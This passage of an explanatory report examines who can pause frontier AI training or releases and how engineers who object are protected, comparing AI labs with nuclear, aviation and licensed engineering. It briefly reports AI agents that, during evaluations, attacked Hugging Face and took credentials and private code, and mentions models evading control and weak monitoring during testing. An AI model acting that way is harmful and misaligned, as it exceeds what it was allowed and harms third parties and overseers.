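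Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait after training a model that "advances the frontier", during which it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. With a fixed wait, nobody has to persuade the company to delay. Two weeks is also about as long as METR had to test Claude Mythos 5.1, so evaluators could do useful work in that time. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and it can end the experiment.

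Anthropic has published less detail than OpenAI about how its executives can be overruled. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, reports that Anthropic's policy is to escalate high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who elect most of the board. The trustees could in principle replace directors who ignored a serious danger, but that would take far longer than stopping a training run.

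At Google DeepMind, internal councils hold the formal power. The same comparison quotes the company's policy that when a model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review and approve a response plan. The examples given are the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. A council might in effect delay a release by refusing to approve a plan. It is unclear from the passage which council makes the final decision, or whether any of them can halt a training run while it considers the plan.

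### What engineers in other industries can do

The main powers compare as follows.

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Senior research and safety leaders at OpenAI | Veto a frontier reinforcement learning run | They share the company's deadlines |
| OpenAI's on-call staff | Pause an activity when they cannot clear an alert | They decide what counts as clear |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Delay or halt a release | Part-time members, few of them independent of the company's board |
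| Anthropic's chief executive | Delay a training run, as in November | Can also reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold | Power to halt a run is unclear |

Executives and directors hold most of these powers. On an offshore rig, by contrast, anyone can stop work that they reasonably expect to cause serious harm. An OpenAI engineer can object, and the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that managers sometimes listen, but the guidelines give the veto to the engineer's superiors. The on-call staff are the main exception, though their power to stop a run depends on an alert rather than on their own judgement that the run is unsafe.

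Companies have a practical argument for letting only senior leaders stop work. If a training run used 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for a day would cost $4.8 million. If any of its thousands of employees could stop a run, a company could lose a great deal of time to stops that turned out to be unnecessary. Few people understand a whole training run, and an engineer who knows only one part of it may misjudge the danger.

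An AI company could adapt Toyota's cord, which brings help before it stops the line. Any engineer working on a training run could pause it for up to an hour, during which someone from outside the training team would have to look at the concern. In the example, the pause would cost at most $200,000. A longer halt could still require a senior decision. The company would learn which engineers had been worried and why, even when they were mistaken.

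Outsiders have even less power. Rosenbacke and colleagues found that none of the frontier developers had described who outside the company could stop anything. The closest thing to such a power in 2026 was a request from the American government. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. A company with much to lose may treat such a request almost as an order, but this arrangement obliges nobody to make the request in time.

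Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor inside each company, on the model of banking. The supervisor would have a short, published list of actions it could halt:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment

A pooled industry fund would pay the supervisor, who would not report to the chief executive. This arrangement would go well beyond what the embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic can do. It would also need to address the shortage of experts, because a supervisor who does not understand a training run will either stop work unnecessarily or defer to the people who do understand it.

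Microsoft's draft code of conduct and Anthropic's published rules for its models both require the model to accept being shut down. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this the right rule for the model, but point out that it leaves open who can shut the model down and who is accountable if they don't.

### Stopping a run, a service and a published model

A paused training run is close to a safe state. The developer can save the parameters, shut down the computers and later resume from the same point, without any customer noticing. But a pause has to cover the activity that poses the risk. The Hugging Face attack took place during evaluations, so pausing training alone would not have prevented it. OpenAI's September pause covered both training and evaluations.

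A pause also does not undo harm already done. Stopping the agents did not return the credentials and private code they had taken from Hugging Face. A pause does not protect a company's secrets from theft either. Westover argues that if a company's security is poor, someone may steal its research methods and use them to build a dangerous model elsewhere, even if the company never finishes one.

A service that people depend on is harder to stop safely. Suppose the supplier of the hospital's discharge-list model found a serious fault and switched the model off at noon on a Friday. The doctors would have to write every list by hand that afternoon, and a tired doctor working through a long record can also leave out a blood thinner. The hospital therefore needs a fallback, just as a reactor needs cooling after it shuts down. The hospital could keep enough staff who remember how to write the lists,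 or the supplier could restore the previous version if it doesn't have the same fault.

The supplier can make a later halt safer by releasing the model gradually. If ten hospitals use the new version in the first month, withdrawing it disrupts only those ten, and the others still have their old procedures. The staggered release that the American government asked for would also make a halt safer, although its purpose was security.

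Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), the model has no safe state, because nobody can recall the copies. The decision to publish is the last chance to stop, so the developer should need stronger evidence of safety than it would for a model on its own computers. The developer can do little to supervise the model afterwards, and Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that their supervisor would have no company to operate within.

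The best time to stop is therefore often before the danger becomes obvious. Westover compares planning to halt at the point of danger to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. The brakes may work less well than the driver expects. This is a good argument for slowing down before a release decision, but it doesn't show how close the danger is.

### The cost of stopping alone

A company that pauses takes the loss itself, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. An invented example with two companies shows why this makes halts rare. If both race ahead, each gets an outcome worth 2. If both pause, each gets 3, because the world is safer. If only one pauses, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 1. Yet both would be better off if they both paused than if they both raced.

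A lot of money is at stake. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing capacity in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it for years ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer.

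The events of 2026 only partly fit this picture. OpenAI paused in August although its closest rival had just said it saw no need to, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. Pausing can benefit the company that pauses in ways the example leaves out. Andrew Freedman, of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Another attack like the one on Hugging Face could also bring lawsuits or new laws, and Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the first.

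But these halts were also short. The September pause lasted 11 days, and Anthropic's delay could turn out to be little more than a month. They show that a company will accept a small loss after a scare, or to avoid one, but nobody has yet seen a leading developer give up its lead.

The companies themselves say they need common rules. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that at a staff meeting in September Sam Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival developers, and adds that agreement might be difficult. In the same month, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national requirements and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's own employees had pressed for something similar, and 394 of them signed a petition called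 Pacing the Frontier, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed.

A company that asks for shared rules may be sincere, or may be explaining why it won't act first. Its support for specific laws is better evidence of its intentions. In September, OpenAI endorsed four Californian bills, including one to designate independent organisations that can assess AI risks and another on the independence of AI auditors. It had previously declined to endorse some of the four. As Lehane describes the bills, none would let anyone halt a training run.

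A shared rule also needs a trigger that outsiders can check. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that pacing should mean giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. That ties the length of the halt to the danger. But nobody can yet measure the danger well, so each company would tend to decide that it had taken enough time, and its rivals could not check whether it had.

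Westover prefers cruder rules until there is a better science of risk. One would bar companies from using any model made in the last six months for AI research, a wait about 13 times as long as Anthropic's. Another would cap the computing power they use for such research. Such rules would sometimes hold back a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. However, an inspector can check a date or a computing bill much more easily than a safety case. A company that knows its rivals are under the same limit also has less to lose by obeying it.

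The usual objection to any American limit on AI development is competition from China. Amodei has said that the perceived need to stay ahead of China restricts how far democracies can slow down. Westover accepts that pausing for too long could let an adversary build powerful AI first. But he puts the American lead at several months and thinks it is larger than it looks, because much Chinese progress builds on American work. If so, American companies could pause for weeks without an international agreement, but would need one to pause for a year. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that rivals have reached such agreements before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites, though missiles are easier to count than computer experiments.

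A company can publish, without waiting for its rivals, who can stop each kind of work, who can overrule them, and whether anyone has used or tested the power to stop work. This would reveal nothing about how the company trains its models, so competition is a poor reason to withhold it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept "we have not yet stopped anything" as an honest answer.

Legislators were considering stronger measures in late 2026. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes proposals in California and Congress to allow emergency shutdowns, none of which had become law by 23 November. It asks what evidence would trigger a shutdown, who would order it and whether anyone has tested the procedure. Even a clear legal power may go unused. The Swiss financial regulator had broad authority over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but never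 used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

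## What protects an engineer who objects?

An engineer with the power to stop work may not use it because doing so could end their career. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a training run will cause serious harm, and stops it. Nine times out of ten, the investigation will find nothing and the company will have lost time and money. The tenth time, the stop prevents the harm, so colleagues may still doubt that it was necessary. The employer sees the losses from every stop, while most of the people who benefit from one never hear about it.

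An engineer who objects can also lose a lot personally. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, had to choose between nearly $2 million in equity and the right to criticise the company. He refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI, and the company backed down after press coverage. Few engineers would take that risk. Other industries have tried to make objecting less risky through laws against retaliation, professional licences, and procedures that oblige someone senior to reply.

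### Laws against retaliation

American law has protected nuclear workers who raise safety concerns since 1978. A worker who is dismissed after raising a concern can complain to the Department of Labor, and must show that the concern contributed to the dismissal, though it need not be the only reason. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. Putting this burden on the employer helps the worker, because the employer holds most of the records and can usually find some other fault with an employee it wants to remove.

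The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also act against the plant. In 1996, after complaints of retaliation at the Millstone power station in Connecticut, it ordered the owner to hire outsiders to oversee how managers treated employees who raised concerns. Millstone's reactors were already shut down over safety problems, and the two that restarted were off for more than two years. An owner in that position has a much stronger reason to change than one that only has to compensate a single worker.

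These laws often fail people who don't fit the definition of an employee. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud against shareholders. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, report that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under it. In many of the dismissed cases, the complainant worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress closed that gap in 2010.

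A law against retaliation usually helps only after the engineer has suffered a loss. The rule that Congress passed after the 737 MAX crashes applies earlier. It forbids supervisors to interfere with employees who certify aircraft for the FAA, so a manufacturer can break it even if nobody loses a job. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for a series of alleged violations. In one alleged violation, a Boeing employee pressed a certification representative to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the representative had found that the plane did not meet the standards.

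### A duty that outranks the employer

The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to put public safety first. If an employer overrules them in a way that endangers life, they must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. The code alone is weak protection, since an employer can dismiss an engineer for following it.

A licence gives the engineer more leverage. In the United States, the drawings for a bridge or a public building generally need the signature and seal of a licensed engineer. If the engineer refuses to sign, a manager cannot sign instead and has to find another licensed engineer, who has the same duty and could also lose a licence. At Thiokol, by contrast, an executive could sign the recommendation to launch Challenger over his engineers' objections.

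An engineer's seal does not guarantee a safe design. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel, killing 114 people, after licensed engineers had approved an inadequate design. Missouri enforced the engineers' duty only afterwards, when it revoked the licences of two of those responsible.

Most software engineers never need a licence. American states license engineers mainly to protect people who use buildings, roads and other public works, and most states exempt staff who design products for a manufacturer. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading society of computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers because it considered this premature.

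That objection applies even more strongly to AI, because a licensing exam needs questions with agreed answers. An examiner could ask how many failure-free trials support a given claim, but not how to show that a model behaves the same in tests as in use, because there is no accepted method. A licence might also make a weak safety case seem more credible than it is.

Supporters of licensing can reply that a duty to the public is valuable even when the science is unsettled, and that not everyone who works on a model would need a licence. A state could require a licensed signature only on a few factual statements, for example that the monitoring software ran throughout a training run. The exam could then cover subjects with established methods, such as hazard analysis, statistics and computer security. This would avoid the main objection, but companies might still look for lenient signatories,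 and honest ones would be hard to find because few experts can assess AI developers.

### Objections that somebody has to answer

A formal dissent procedure gives an engineer a written reply and leaves a record for later investigators. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel that has not worked on the issue reviews the opinion, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal. Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, used the procedure in 2013 to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner had resolved questions about newly discovered earthquake faults. The commission rejected his argument and his appeal, but it had to explain its reasons.

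Some OpenAI employees objected without that kind of record. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats that cites New York Times reporting. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress in August.

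OpenAI has since introduced a dissenting report for frontier training runs, but the person assigned to write it may not know what a worried colleague knows. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to offer staff an anonymous channel. According to the law's text on FindLaw, the company must give monthly updates to anyone who reports a danger. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. If the two employees had been able to use such a channel, OpenAI's directors should have seen both the warning and the executives' answer.

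Anonymity is harder to preserve in a small team. If just four people knew that a monitor was off, managers who read a report about it would have only those four to suspect.

### From the 2024 letter to SB 53

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports. They also said that confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

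The next month, OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that they had filed a complaint about the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements. Senator Charles Grassley then took up the issue, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024).

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, partly covers dangers that break no law by letting some employees report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

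This test is hard to apply in advance. An OpenAI engineer who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face would have needed good reason to think that such an attack could do $1 billion of damage. Any employee can report a violation of SB 53 itself, regardless of the amount of harm, but that helps only if the company has broken the law. OpenAI's framework under the act covers internal models only in some cases, so poor monitoring of an unreleased model might not have counted as a violation.

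The protection for reporting catastrophic risks covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a court could read this to include everyone in information security, or only a few members of the safety team. Contractors and outside evaluators get no protection, although companies often hire contractors to test models. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but legislators removed them, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

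The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. SB 53 treats a frontier developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and a company at that threshold takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. A lawsuit is a more serious threat to the company. SB 53 uses the same burden of proof as the nuclear law. A judge can also issue a temporary order against retaliation while the case continues, and when deciding whether to issue one, must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence.

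### New York, Europe and Congress

Other rules protect different people and different kinds of report.

| Rule | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and violations of the act |
| California's general law | All employees | Violations of any law, including SB 53 |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Violations of law, and serious dangers to public health or safety |
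| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws |
| Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, and contractors | Violations of federal law related to AI, and substantial dangers to safety, health or national security |

New York's general law suits AI better than SB 53 in one way, because it covers a significant danger to even one person, as LawAI notes. The EU directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent, while SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and to certain people within the company, but not to the press.

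In May 2025 Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the Senate, with support from both parties. The bill would stop companies from using a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected report, and would entitle a worker who proved retaliation to reinstatement and double back pay. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed the bill in committee in July 2026, and in August its supporters were still asking Congress to strengthen it.

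Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want several changes. The bill protects a report of danger only if the company failed "to appropriately respond", so an employer could cite almost any response as a defence. It also seems to leave out employees of independent evaluators such as METR, who work neither for the developer nor as its contractors. Double back pay may not deter a wealthy company. If a researcher earned $400,000 a year and lost $5 million in unvested shares, double back pay for two years would be $1.6 million. The courts have not settled whether such a researcher could recover the shares.

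### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang had co-led the company's safety case programme. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three believed OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken.

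OpenAI denied this. It said a thorough investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Constantin reports that the company had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

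Korbak and colleagues replied in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that their jobs required close contact with outsiders and that the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written during the investigation. Balesni said he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had seen a sensitive email because the IT department had failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and she reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking to the press.

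Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing the messages and the policies. A company developing dangerous technology needs to control its secrets, and disappearing messages make it harder to check what someone shared. But if the policies were as clear as OpenAI says, it could publish the relevant parts. The researchers asked the company to tell staff exactly how they may work with outside safety groups, which would be useful no matter who is right about the dismissals.

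SB 53 might not have helped them. As safety researchers, they would probably have counted as covered employees, but the act does not protect a conversation with an outside researcher. They would have had to show that a protected report, such as a warning to a manager about a catastrophic danger, contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have had to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

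An earlier case also raised the problem of proving retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that such cases can discourage other employees from objecting even if nobody can prove retaliation.

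The 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October and asked for answers by 13 November, though such a letter does not oblige a company to reply. They asked what the three researchers had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and to keep the company's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. OpenAI later said that pause had ended four weeks before the letter.

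### Researchers who are hard to replace

Some AI researchers have protection that few engineers in other industries have, because rival companies badly want to hire them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026), which summarises an October Axios report, describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers. Some researchers have publicly criticised their employers' decisions, and staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined campaigns for stronger safety measures and government oversight.

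A researcher can also resign. *A gamble with our lives* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and warned that AI companies "are gambling with our lives". Someone who resigns can speak more freely but loses access to new evidence and any chance to stop a particular run.

In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' strongest unreleased models were unsafe to release. Farrell (2026) says in *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* that the report drew on more than two dozen sources. Some wanted training to stop, while others thought the companies could learn to control the models. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold models back.

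Many of these employees spoke anonymously, perhaps because they feared retaliation or wanted to avoid breaking a confidentiality agreement. Bargaining power also depends on the job. A famous researcher can threaten to join a competitor, but a contractor who reads test transcripts for an hourly wage is easy to replace, even though they may be the first to notice a problem.
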